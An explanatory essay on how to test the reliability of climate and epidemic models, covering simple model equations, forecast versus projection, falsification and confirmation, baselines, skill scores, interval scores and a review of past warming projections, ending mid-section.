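# How to Judge the Track Records of Climate and Epidemic Models

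## What climate and epidemic models do, and what it means to call one reliable

A climate model is a set of equations that calculates temperatures, rainfall and similar quantities over decades or centuries from assumptions about sunlight, greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy. An epidemic model calculates numbers of cases, hospital admissions or deaths over weeks or months from assumptions or recent data about infection. Governments consult climate models when they set emissions targets and plan sea defences, and epidemic models when they order vaccines, prepare hospital beds or limit gatherings. People can check both kinds of prediction against events, though they must wait a few weeks to check a forecast of next month's influenza admissions and decades to check the warming predicted for a given path of emissions.

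### From forcing to warming

The simplest climate models, called energy-balance models, represent little besides energy. In *Climate Science*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2024) describes them as reducing the climate system to one or a few points that receive radiation from the sun and emit radiation to space. Forcing drives these models. It is a change in the Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the climate system, for example from added carbon dioxide, and is measured in watts per square metre.

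A common version has two layers, one for the air and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. With the symbols slightly simplified, its equations in *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (2024) are:

C × (change in T per year) = F − λT − γ(T − D)

C_d × (change in D per year) = γ(T − D)

T is the warming of the upper layer since pre-industrial times, D is the warming of the deep ocean, and F is the forcing. λT is the extra heat that a warmer surface sends back to space. γ(T − D) is the heat that flows into the deep ocean, which increases with the difference in warming between the two layers. C and C_d are the heat capacities of the upper layer and the deep ocean, meaning how much heat each must absorb to warm by one degree.

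*Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) lists average values for these numbers, which researchers obtained by fitting the two-layer model to larger climate models: C = 7.3, C_d = 106, γ = 0.73, λ = 1.13, and a forcing of 6.9 watts per square metre for a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so a doubling gives half of that, 3.45. If carbon dioxide doubles overnight and stays there, the surface warms by 1.7 °C in the first ten years. Warming then slows, reaching 2.2 °C after a century, 2.9 °C after five centuries, and finally 3.45 / 1.13, or about 3.1 °C. The deep ocean causes the delay. While it is still cold, it removes heat from the surface almost as if that heat were escaping to space, which keeps surface warming near 3.45 / (1.13 + 0.73), or 1.9 °C. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response*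 (2026) derives the same proportion between forcing and warming for the limiting case in which the upper layer stores no heat and the deep ocean has not yet warmed.

The fitted numbers are uncertain. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) uses a deep-ocean heat capacity of 91 instead of 106 because it leaves out one large model that looked like an outlier. In the run above, using 91 with γ at 0.74 raises the warming after a century from 2.23 to 2.28 °C, which hardly matters for most uses.

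General circulation models start from the physics of moving air and water. Modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, typically about 100 km wide in the atmosphere, and write equations of fluid motion and heat for each box. A computer solves the equations in steps of minutes to hours until it has simulated a century. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers estimate their average effect from the temperature, wind and other conditions of the whole box, a practice called parameterisation. The output is simulated weather, and scientists calculate its averages and ranges to describe the climate. They can also run the same model with different influences on the climate. Parker reports that runs with only natural influences since the nineteenth century are not close to the observed warming, while runs that add greenhouse gases and other human influences roughly match it.

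Some numbers in such a model have no firm value from theory or measurement. Tuning means setting them so that the output fits observations. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) calls this practice "calibration" and gives the forcing from aerosols as a prominent example. Aerosols are fine particles in the air, many of which reflect sunlight. It is disputed whether observations used for tuning can also count in the model's favour.

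### From infections to an epidemic curve

The classic epidemic model dates from 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published its equations. Modellers sort a population into compartments, in the basic case people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and write rules for how many move between them. For example, a town of 100,000 might have 1,000 people infected with a disease that lasts one week and leaves those who recover immune. If each infected person would infect two others when everybody is susceptible, new infections each week equal 2 × (people infected now) × (share of the town still susceptible).

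| Week | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 97,020 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 93,178 | 3,842 | 2,980 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 86,018 | 7,160 | 6,822 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 73,700 | 12,318 | 13,982 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 55,543 | 18,157 | 26,300 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 35,373 | 20,170 | 44,457 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 21,104 | 14,269 | 64,627 | 0.42 |
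| 8 | 15,081 | 6,023 | 78,896 | 0.30 |

The last column is the average number of people one infected person infects at that point, which here is twice the susceptible share. Once it drops below 1, the epidemic shrinks, although more than a third of the town is still susceptible. By the end, about 87 per cent of the town has caught the disease. The crude weekly steps raise that figure. A continuous-time version, with infections that last a week on average, gives about 80 per cent.

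A statistical model finds a pattern in recent numbers and extends it, without needing to represent how people infect one another. The simplest one would take the growth in the town's infections between weeks 2 and 3, a factor of 1.86, and assume that it continues every week. That gives about 13,300 infections for week 4, only 8 per cent too high, but about 46,300 for week 6, more than double the 20,170 in the table. This comparison favours the compartmental model, because the figures in the table are that model's own output. In a real town nobody knows the true transmission rate or how many people are already immune, and for a week or two ahead a trend may well be the safer guide.

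### Forecasts, projections and hindcasts

A forecast is an unconditional statement of what will happen, while a projection describes what will happen if a set of stated conditions, called a scenario, holds. The glossary of the CGIAR Climate Data Hub, a climate-data guide for agricultural research, likewise distinguishes climate projections from predictions because projections depend on a specific emissions scenario.

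The conditions can matter more than anything else in the model. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published ranges for warming by the end of this century relative to 1995–2014. Parker quotes two that do not overlap: 0.2 to 1.0 °C under a path of very low emissions, and 2.4 to 4.8 °C under a very high one. In the town, if people halve their contacts from week 4 on, infections fall from 12,318 to 9,078 and then to 5,866, and never reach the peak of 20,170. The missing peak would not be evidence against the model, because the condition for the higher projection was not met.

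A hindcast is a model run over a past period whose outcome people already knew when they built or ran the model. In a published exchange, Lloyd and Parker (2009), *Confirmation and Climate Models*, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd describes how climate scientists check models against the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when large ice sheets covered land and greenhouse gas levels were low. Such periods let scientists test a model outside the narrow range of conditions that modern instruments have recorded.

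### Why a distant climate can be easier than next month's weather

Small differences in the atmosphere grow over time. Two simulations that start with almost identical winds and temperatures drift apart within a couple of weeks, until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. Instruments can't measure the starting state exactly, so nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next month.

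Yet both simulations will have cold Januaries and warm Julys, because the seasons depend on how much sunlight reaches each latitude. Climate is weather averaged over a long period, usually thirty years according to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research. The site describes models as tools for estimating trends, not single events. In the two-layer model above, the final warming depends on F and λ, not on the weather on the day that carbon dioxide doubled.

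Over a decade the matter is less clear-cut, because the climate also varies without any forcing, which scientists call internal variability. Parker recounts how Huber and Knutti (2014) searched unforced simulations for fifteen-year stretches in which the tropical Pacific behaved as it did during the slow warming of roughly 1998 to 2013. In those stretches the globe tended to cool by 0.06 °C a decade, give or take 0.12. Such swings can hide a good part of a decade's forced warming, which is around 0.2 °C, but not fifty years' worth, because the swings reverse and the forced warming accumulates.

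The inputs to an epidemic model are harder to know in advance than those to a climate model. Carbon dioxide builds up slowly and stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so the next decade's climate forcing is already partly settled. The corresponding input for an epidemic is contact between people, which can change in a week.

### Popper: a prediction must be able to fail

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, asked when a theory should count as scientific. He gave little weight to confirmations, because a believer who looks for them can find them for nearly any theory. He had met followers of Freud and Adler who could explain every kind of human behaviour, including both a man drowning a child and a man dying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and an observation of no displacement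 would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be capable of conflicting with possible observations.

Applied to models, Popper's criterion rules out many vague claims. "The climate will become more unstable" is compatible with almost any outcome, while "Under this emissions path the world will warm by between 1.0 and 1.8 °C by 2070" excludes a great many. Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation, which is good advice for anyone who plans to score a model.

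Being testable does not make a model reliable, and Popper did not claim that it did. He wrote that he was asking what separates science from non-science, not whether a theory is true or acceptable. A false theory can still be scientific, and his example was Marx's early account of the coming revolution, whose predictions he considered testable and in fact falsified. Likewise, a climate model that projected six degrees of cooling from rising emissions would be testable but unreliable.

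A model may earn trust by surviving tests. Popper called such survival "corroboration", but he described it as "merely a critical report on the quality of past performance" and denied that it could predict future performance. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) pointed out that this gives a person who must act no basis for choosing between theories. Countless theories fit the past equally well and disagree about the future. Popper's ally John Watkins answered that it is rational to choose the better corroborated theory because there is no other basis for the choice. Salmon replied that there is always another, such as tossing a coin, and that Watkins still had not given a reason to prefer the track record.

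Salmon seems right about this, at least for decisions about sea walls and hospital beds. Calling a model reliable means making a claim about cases nobody has observed yet. Past successes can support that claim only if there is also some reason to think the new cases resemble the old ones.

### Oreskes and colleagues: partial confirmation at best

In the 1990s, regulators asked for "verified" and "validated" models of places like Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for the most radioactive American nuclear waste. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that no model of a natural system can meet this demand. Verifying a statement means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can interfere. Models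 of nature are open because their input values are incomplete, they smooth over detail smaller than their grid, and the measurements used to test them rest on further assumptions.

When the output disagrees with observation, therefore, a modeller often cannot tell which assumption is wrong. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output. Suppose that in the imaginary town each infected person could infect four others instead of two, but half the town is already immune. First-week infections are again 1,980. In week 2 this version gives 3,764 infections and the original gives 3,842, a difference well within the error of most case counts. By week 6 this version gives 7,142 and the original gives 20,170. The first two weeks of data would not be enough to verify either version.

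Oreskes and colleagues point out that inferring a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Given "if it rains I will stay at home," finding the speaker at home does not prove that it is raining. Matches between predictions and observations can confirm a model only to a degree, by making it more probable, and more numerous and varied matches confirm it more strongly. A model that fits the past well may also fit less well later, because small errors in the inputs can grow over longer periods and the system itself can change. The paper cites a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked old groundwater predictions and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

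Oreskes and colleagues use the term "benchmarking" for checking a computer's answer against an exact mathematical solution. This would catch the gap between 87 and 80 per cent in the town's final total, but it does not solve the problem, because it would provide no information about any actual town.

The argument applies so broadly that it may not help someone choose between models. The paper acknowledges that no general claim about nature can ever be certain, so verification is as impossible for the best theories in physics as for a poor model of an aquifer. They differ in the amount and kind of partial confirmation they have, and the paper offers little guidance on how to tell when there is enough.

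### Parker: adequate for what?

Lloyd thought climate models had more support than they usually got credit for. A model that matches observed rainfall, winds and ocean temperatures as well as global temperature, each checked against separate data, is better supported than a model that matches only one of these. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that such matches might confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but not the model itself.

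Parker's reason, given in *Model Evaluation* (2020), is that modellers usually know from the outset that a model is false as a complete description, because it contains simplifications and sometimes outright fictions. Calling such a model confirmed invites people to trust all of its output when only part has been checked. Lloyd cites a comparison of climate models which found that, in most cases, a model that was accurate for one variable was not equally accurate for another. She therefore treats each further match as new evidence. The finding supports Parker's caution at least as well, since a good record on temperature evidently does not show that a model is accurate on rainfall.

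Whether a model is adequate for a purpose can be tested only if the purpose is specific. Adding a named emissions path to an example from Steele and Werndl gives a suitable hypothesis, that model M, started from the climate of 2026, will give the change in global mean surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C, provided that emissions follow SSP3-7.0, a relatively high IPCC standard scenario. Each part of this hypothesis matters. If the tolerance were 0.05 °C, internal variability alone could make the hypothesis fail. If the hypothesis were about summer rainfall in Kenya, a model that passed before might fail badly, and the two-layer model, which might do respectably on the original, does not include rainfall. The purpose also determines which evidence is relevant. Steele and Werndl note that many scientists would regard past temperature changes as relevant to the original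 hypothesis, though some worry that past data cannot show whether a model will be adequate in the future. Past rainfall is relevant to that hypothesis only if scientists understand how rainfall and temperature are connected.

Researchers applied this way of thinking to a recent generation of climate models. According to Parker, many of the models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report projected much more warming than expected, yet scored well on the usual broad comparisons with past climate. Researchers then ran narrower tests, one of which compared simulated and observed temperature trends from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were the main influence that changed. Many of the "hot" models did poorly on these tests. For its global temperature ranges, the IPCC stopped counting every model equally and relied on studies that gave such models less weight.

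The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that the standard is too demanding, because scientists often cannot establish that a climate model will be right to within a stated margin decades from now. Parker agrees and suggests using models for a more modest purpose, such as showing which changes are real possibilities. That is a fair answer, but an engineer who must choose the height of a wall would want more information than that.

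In her 2020 paper she also distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability, by which she means that a given type of user, working in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to succeed. People can sometimes test reliability directly, by trying the model on a sample of such occasions. A team that forecasts hospital admissions every Monday, two weeks ahead and to within 20 per cent, collects about fifty outcomes a year, though outcomes from neighbouring weeks are not independent. The fifty-year temperature hypothesis will have a single outcome, in 2076, which will test it directly only if emissions stay close to SSP3-7.0. Until then, scientists have to rely on indirect tests, on other periods or variables, and must argue in each case that success there carries over.

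## Setting up a fair test: the predictions, the baseline and the score

Anyone scoring a model has to decide which predictions to count, which observations to compare them with, which baseline the model should beat and how to measure error. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the outcomes can reach almost any verdict, often without intending to, so it is best to write them down beforehand.

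### Recovering the prediction as published

A fair test starts with the original document, because it needs the prediction's quantity, place, period, condition and range, and summaries leave some of these out. The IPCC's first report, from 1990, estimated that global mean temperature would rise by about 0.3 °C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C, if emissions followed a path it called business as usual. People often quote only the 0.3, but that number is a projection only when given with its emissions path, and readers need the range to tell whether warming of 0.2 °C per decade would count as a miss.

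A fair test compares a forecast with measurements of the quantity it predicted. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, extended the IPCC's warming rate of 0.03 °C a year from the 1991 temperature and compared the result with two records for 1992 to 2008. Against the thermometer record of the Hadley Centre, the British Met Office's climate research centre, the errors added up to 0.98 times those of a forecast that temperature would stay at its 1991 level. Against a satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, they added up to 1.82 times those of the no-change forecast. The thermometers give the fairer test because the IPCC had projected temperature at the surface, whereas satellites pick up microwaves from a deep layer of air.

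Epidemic forecasters sometimes change the quantity they forecast partway through a track record. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013/14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of its forecasts. Teams forecast influenza-like illness up to 2019/20 and hospital admissions from 2021/22, so a single average error for the whole decade would mix errors in two different quantities.

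### Choosing the sample before looking at the outcomes

Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, recall the ecologist Kenneth Watt, who warned in 1970 that the world was cooling towards an ice age. The warning was badly wrong. Critics could list many failures like it and defenders could list many successes, but neither list would give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the forecasts that never became famous.

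Suppose that severe influenza seasons come one year in ten, with no warning signs. Every autumn, one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a severe season, and an alarmist predicts one with certainty. After a hundred years there have been about ten severe seasons. Journalists who look back only at those ten find that the alarmist predicted every one, while the other forecaster gave each a low chance. Over all hundred seasons, the alarmist raised about ninety false alarms, and the 10 per cent forecast matched how often severe seasons came. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, forecasters do best by always predicting one, a problem that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) named.

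The same selection also makes good forecasts look bad. Outcomes land both above and below calibrated forecasts, but the most extreme outcomes are mostly ones that landed above. If a reviewer looks only at those, extreme events seem to have been underestimated even when nothing is wrong with the forecasts, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. Lists of successful predictions mislead for a similar reason. If a thousand people each toss a coin every autumn to predict whether the season will be worse or milder than the last, on average about one of them will be right ten years in a row. An article about that person's record could be accurate, but the record would not be evidence of forecasting skill.

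Reviewers can avoid this problem by selecting forecasts using only facts that were available before the outcome. One such rule is to include every forecast that a team published on a Monday between October and May, for every US state. Another is to include every published projection that gives both a future path of forcing and the warming that follows from it. Researchers who applied a rule of this kind to projections of global warming since 1970 ended up with 17. Grouping forecasts by what they predicted is also safe. For example, a reviewer can collect all the occasions on which a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance and check whether the event followed about one time in ten, as it should if the forecasts are calibrated.

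Forecasters can also bias a sample by not submitting forecasts. A team that skips the weeks when an epidemic is changing direction will be scored on easier forecasts than a team that submits every week, so a comparison should use only the weeks and places that both covered.

### Archives and the EPIFORGE guidelines

These rules work only if somebody kept all the forecasts, including the inaccurate ones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers predicted different outcomes and measured their accuracy in different ways. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, which describes shared software and standards for collaborative modelling projects, reports that this lack of coordination limited what models could contribute to policy.

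Forecast hubs were the main way to set up a fair test of COVID-19 models. Teams submitted weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in one format. Cramer, Huang and Wang (2022) explain that a time stamp lets anyone verify when each forecast became public, and they compare the hub to a public, independent registration system. A European hub followed in 2021. It collected forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 countries and scored them against weekly counts from Johns Hopkins University, according to *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that both hubs accepted every submission that met their technical requirements. Organisers therefore could not bias the sample by quietly dropping models that looked bad.

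Other archives serve more than one disease or field. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2021) presents a standard store for probabilistic forecasts. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *Ecological Forecast Standards* ask researchers to archive a forecast before the new observations become available. This timing distinguishes a forecast from a hindcast, and readers often can't verify it from the published paper alone.

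*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines, a checklist of 19 items that an epidemic forecasting paper should report. A steering committee drafted 20 items and invited 69 modellers and users of models to judge them, and 46 took part. They rated each item from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email. Items that averaged 8 or more were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and the rest were settled at a meeting in January 2020.

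Several items on the checklist are what a later reviewer needs. Authors should define the target, justify how far ahead they forecast, and state whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards. They should also explain the forecast's uncertainty, compare the model with a benchmark and, if they release the forecasts as data, ideally provide a time-stamped version. If the model assumes anything about future health measures, they should state and justify that too. Pollett and colleagues stress that the list covers reporting and does not tell anyone how to forecast. A full score therefore doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, but it does make the accuracy possible to check. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* turned the checklist into a scoring tool for studies that map the risk of mosquito-borne viruses. It has nine criteria worth up to two points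 each, and a study with fewer than 10 of the 18 points rates as low in reporting quality.

### Choosing a baseline

An error of 0.1 °C or of 500 hospital admissions means little by itself. The usual way to give it meaning is to ask how much of a simple rival's error the model removed:

skill score = 1 − (model's error) / (baseline's error)

*Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* uses this formula to check a model of death and disease. The baseline holds each country's 2009 value constant through 2010–19. The error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The paper caps the largest errors so that a few of them don't dominate the result. A score of 0.3 would mean that the model's error was 30 per cent smaller than the baseline's.

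More than one rule could serve as the "simple rival", and the choice affects how a model compares. In the imaginary town, continuing the growth up to week 3 gave a good forecast for week 4, whereas assuming no change would have given about 5,200 infections too few. For week 6, assuming no change is off by about 2,000 infections and continuing the growth by about 6,600. A mediocre model would have beaten only the no-change baseline in week 4 and only the continued-growth baseline in week 6.

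The CDC's hubs chose a baseline that predicts no change, with a spread of possible values around that prediction. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, describes the method. The median for every future week is the last observed value. To set the spread, the baseline pools the past week-to-week changes and their opposites, so that it favors neither rises nor falls. If admissions had moved by +10, −30 and +20, it would treat rises and falls of 10, 20 and 30 as equally likely next week, except that its forecasts never go below zero.

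Other baselines are defensible, and they give very different results. *Mind the Baseline* compares ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 per cent to 93 per cent depending on the baseline used, and the ranking of the models changed as well. No baseline met all of the study's criteria. Results also depend on how strong the baseline is meant to be. The Australian COVID-19 study scored each model against the ensemble of all of them, and every model scored below zero, meaning it did worse than the ensemble. The ensemble was hard to beat, as it was one of the two best forecasts about two-thirds of the time.

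### The dispute over "no change" for global temperature

People also disagree about the right baseline for climate models. Green and colleagues concluded that it should be a forecast of no change in global temperature, because an 800,000-year Antarctic ice-core record shows large irregular swings and no obvious trend. They tested this by using each year's temperature from 1850 on as the forecast for every later year up to a century ahead, which gave 10,750 forecasts. The average error was 0.18 °C at twenty years and 0.24 °C at fifty. They argued that these errors were so small that even a perfect forecast would hardly help policymakers.

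They then compared the IPCC's projected warming of 0.03 °C a year with this benchmark. For forecasts starting in each year from 1991 to 2007, the IPCC rate's errors were 0.84 times as large as the benchmark's, a skill score of 0.16. Since seventeen years is a short test of a long-term projection, they also applied the rate to the period from 1851 to 1975. There its errors were 7.67 times as large as the benchmark's, a skill score of −6.67. For forecasts 91 to 100 years ahead, the ratio reached 12.6.

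The second test is much weaker than it looks. A rise of 0.03 °C a year for 125 years comes to 3.75 °C, but the IPCC projected that rate for rapidly growing emissions. Between 1850 and 1975 carbon dioxide rose from roughly 285 to 331 parts per million, about a fifth of a doubling on the logarithmic scale used for forcing. The two-layer model's rule of thumb, 1.9 °C of early warming per doubling, gives about 0.4 °C for that rise. Green and colleagues wrongly called the period analogous to the IPCC's scenario, so their test refutes a projection that nobody had made.

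The ice core is a poor guide for a related reason. It describes a climate in which nobody was adding greenhouse gases at today's rate, and it comes from one place, as Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, remark. They are forecasting researchers, not climate modellers, and they had complaints about climate models too, but they did not find the case for "no change" strong at ten to twenty years. They took hindcasts from a Hadley Centre model that started from the observed state of the air and ocean and used the observed greenhouse gases, and set them beside statistical methods that used only past data. These are average errors for temperature ten years ahead, in °C:

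| Method | Error, 1992–2007 | Hadley model's skill score against it | Error, 1948–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.202 | 0.37 | 0.152 |
| Autoregression (a weighted sum of past values) | 0.169 | 0.25 | 0.140 |
| Average of all the statistical methods | 0.133 | 0.05 | 0.133 |
| Holt's method (a recent trend, extended) | 0.088 | −0.44 | 0.184 |
| Hadley climate model | 0.127 | | |

Over the same sixteen years, the climate model's error was more than a third smaller than that of a forecast of no change, but 44 per cent larger than that of Holt's method, which keeps a running estimate of the current level and slope and continues the slope.

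The last column gives reason to doubt that Holt's method is the right baseline, since over sixty years it did worse than a forecast of no change. It did well from 1992 to 2007 because temperature rose steadily, which nobody choosing a baseline in 1982 could have predicted. Choosing the baseline after seeing which did best is the same mistake as judging models by their famous failures. Fildes and Kourentzes concede that trying many statistical methods against one climate model biases the comparison against the model.

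Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, emphasized this instability. The rankings changed with the period and the horizon and rested on very few independent events, so it remained unclear whether the statistical methods were really better. He suggested averaging over five or ten years instead of scoring single years. He also doubted that decadal tests reveal much about projections for the end of the century, because internal variability matters much more over ten years than over a hundred. That seems right, but it means long projections have even fewer direct tests.

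The defenders of "no change" read the 2011 results as support. *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, a reply from their side, states that six inexpensive statistical methods all beat the climate models over the twenty years to 2007, and that on average these methods forecast only 0.007 °C of warming a year. But Fildes and Kourentzes had no twenty-year runs from a climate model, and at ten years the Hadley model beat four of their seven individual methods. The average trend is low partly because two of the methods always forecast a flat line.

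Temperatures recorded since then provide a better test than either side had. Green and colleagues forecast that every remaining year of the century would stay within 0.5 °C of 2008. In NASA's record, 2023 was about 0.6 °C warmer than 2008, and 2024 about 0.7 °C warmer. Fildes and Kourentzes published forecasts of the temperature rise from 2007 to 2017. Holt's method gave 0.30 °C, a neural network that used carbon dioxide emissions gave 0.16 °C, and the no-change forecast was zero. The actual rise was about 0.25 °C, so the no-change forecast had the largest error of the three, though one year proves little.

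A no-change forecast of temperature a decade or more ahead is too easy to beat while forcing keeps rising. A careful tester would choose two baselines in advance, no change and a continuation of the recent trend, and report the skill score against both.

### Choosing a score

With single-number predictions the average absolute error will often do. Forecasts with ranges need more, because a forecaster can be wrong about the uncertainty as well as the number. The simplest check is coverage:

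coverage = (outcomes that fell inside the interval) / (all outcomes)

If a team issues fifty 95 per cent intervals, 47 or 48 of them should contain the outcome. If only 35 do, the team is overconfident. But a forecaster could achieve about 95 per cent coverage without forecasting anything, by giving an interval from zero to ten million for 19 out of every 20 predictions and a very narrow interval for the other one.

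A good score must therefore also charge for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one that the COVID-19 hubs adopted. For a single interval from l to u, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

where α is the share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to fall outside, 0.5 for a 50 per cent interval and 0.05 for a 95 per cent one. An outcome inside costs only the width. A miss costs more the further it lies outside, and the penalty is steeper for intervals that claimed more certainty, 40 times the distance at 95 per cent against 4 times at 50 per cent.

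The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m, for an outcome y:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over the intervals of (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

The hubs use eleven intervals and a median, but two intervals are enough to show how the score works. Forecasts A and B both have a median of 100 hospital admissions. A is more confident, with a 50 per cent interval of 80 to 120 and a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 170. B's corresponding intervals are 60 to 140 and 0 to 200.

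| | A, if 110 occurs | B, if 110 occurs | A, if 180 occurs | B, if 180 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median: ½ × distance | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% interval: 0.25 × IS | 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 95% interval: 0.025 × IS | 3 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Sum | 18 | 30 | 123 | 105 |
| WIS (sum / 2.5) | 7.2 | 12 | 49.2 | 42 |

The 70 in the third column, for instance, is a quarter of 280, which is the interval's width of 40 plus 4 × 60, because 180 lies 60 above the interval's upper end. When the outcome is 110, A scores better because it is more precise. When the outcome is 180, both forecasts miss with their medians and 50 per cent intervals, but A misses by more and its 95 per cent interval also misses, so A scores worse for its overconfidence. A scores better when the outcome lies between 68 and 132, and B scores better otherwise. Whether A's confidence was justified depends on how often outcomes fall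 outside those limits, which takes many forecasts to find out.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper. Raising the upper end of a 95 per cent interval by one admission always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster believes the chance of an outcome above the upper end is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The expected score is best when that chance is exactly 2.5 per cent, which is where the upper end of an honest 95 per cent interval belongs.

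A plausible score can reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight scored each team by the logarithm of the total probability it had given to the observed range of influenza activity and the ranges close to it, in order to reward forecasts that were near enough for practical use. Suppose there are only three ranges, low, medium and high, and neighbouring ranges count as near enough. A forecaster believes that low and high each have a 45 per cent chance and medium 10 per cent. Reporting this honestly scores the logarithm of 0.55 if activity turns out to be low or high. Reporting that medium is certain scores the logarithm of 1, the best possible score, whatever happens, even though the forecaster thinks medium is the least likely outcome.

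Proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. One had an average of 60 and a wide spread, the other an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does slightly better on the ordinary logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on WIS, where lower is better, scoring 87.8 against 103.9 because it was nearer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, a manager who prepared for the one-in-twenty bad case would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Both are far too few, but the second would have left ten fewer patients without a bed. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single badly misjudged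 probability would do serious harm.

The last step is to average the scores. The average of a proper score is still proper, but WIS is in the units of the data, so a few large places or the longest horizons can dominate it. One precaution is to report each horizon separately. Another is to score the logarithms of the counts, so that a 20 per cent error weighs about the same in a small territory as in a large state. The Australian study did this with a close relative of WIS. Differences between averages are also hard to interpret, because forecasts for neighbouring weeks and places tend to go wrong together. Bracher and colleagues note that the standard test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted version that allows for this. A model that beats another by a few per cent over one winter may have been luckier in one wave.

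## Separating model errors from wrong emissions assumptions: warming projections since 1970

A projection of global warming can miss for two unrelated reasons. The model may respond too strongly or too weakly to forcing, or the modellers may have given it a path of greenhouse gases that the world did not follow. Distinguishing these errors requires records of forcing as well as temperature. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, used both to score 17 projections from 1970 to 2001, in the first systematic test of old warming projections.

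### Choosing the projections

The team searched papers from before the early 1990s for those that gave both a series of future global temperatures, with at least two dates, and the forcing behind it, including at least a path of carbon dioxide. Eleven papers qualified. Manabe, Mitchell and Benson each wrote one in 1970, and the others were by Rasool and Schneider (1971), Sawyer (1972), Broecker (1975), Nordhaus (1977), Schneider and Thompson (1981), James Hansen's group at NASA (1981 and 1988), and Manabe and Stouffer (1993). Hansen's 1981 paper had two scenarios and his 1988 paper had three, so the 11 papers gave 14 projections. Most later projections came from the IPCC, so the team added the main projection from each of its first three reports, for a total of 17. They also scored the 2007 report but left it out of the count because ten years of data were too few.

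The selection rule doesn't depend on how projections turned out, so the sample includes at least one bad one, by Rasool and Schneider. The team scored each projection from its publication to 2017, the last year of their forcing estimates, or to the projection's final year if that came sooner. They used five temperature records and, because the forcing history is uncertain, 1,000 versions of it.

### Warming over time, and warming per unit of forcing

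The first test compares the projected temperature trend with the observed one. The second compares implied TCR, which measures how much the temperature rose for a given rise in forcing:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in human-caused forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is in degrees per doubling. If forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre in a decade and temperature by 0.2 °C, implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 1.85 °C. The two-layer model described earlier used 3.45 instead, but the choice doesn't affect the comparison, because the same number multiplies both the model's ratio and the observed one.

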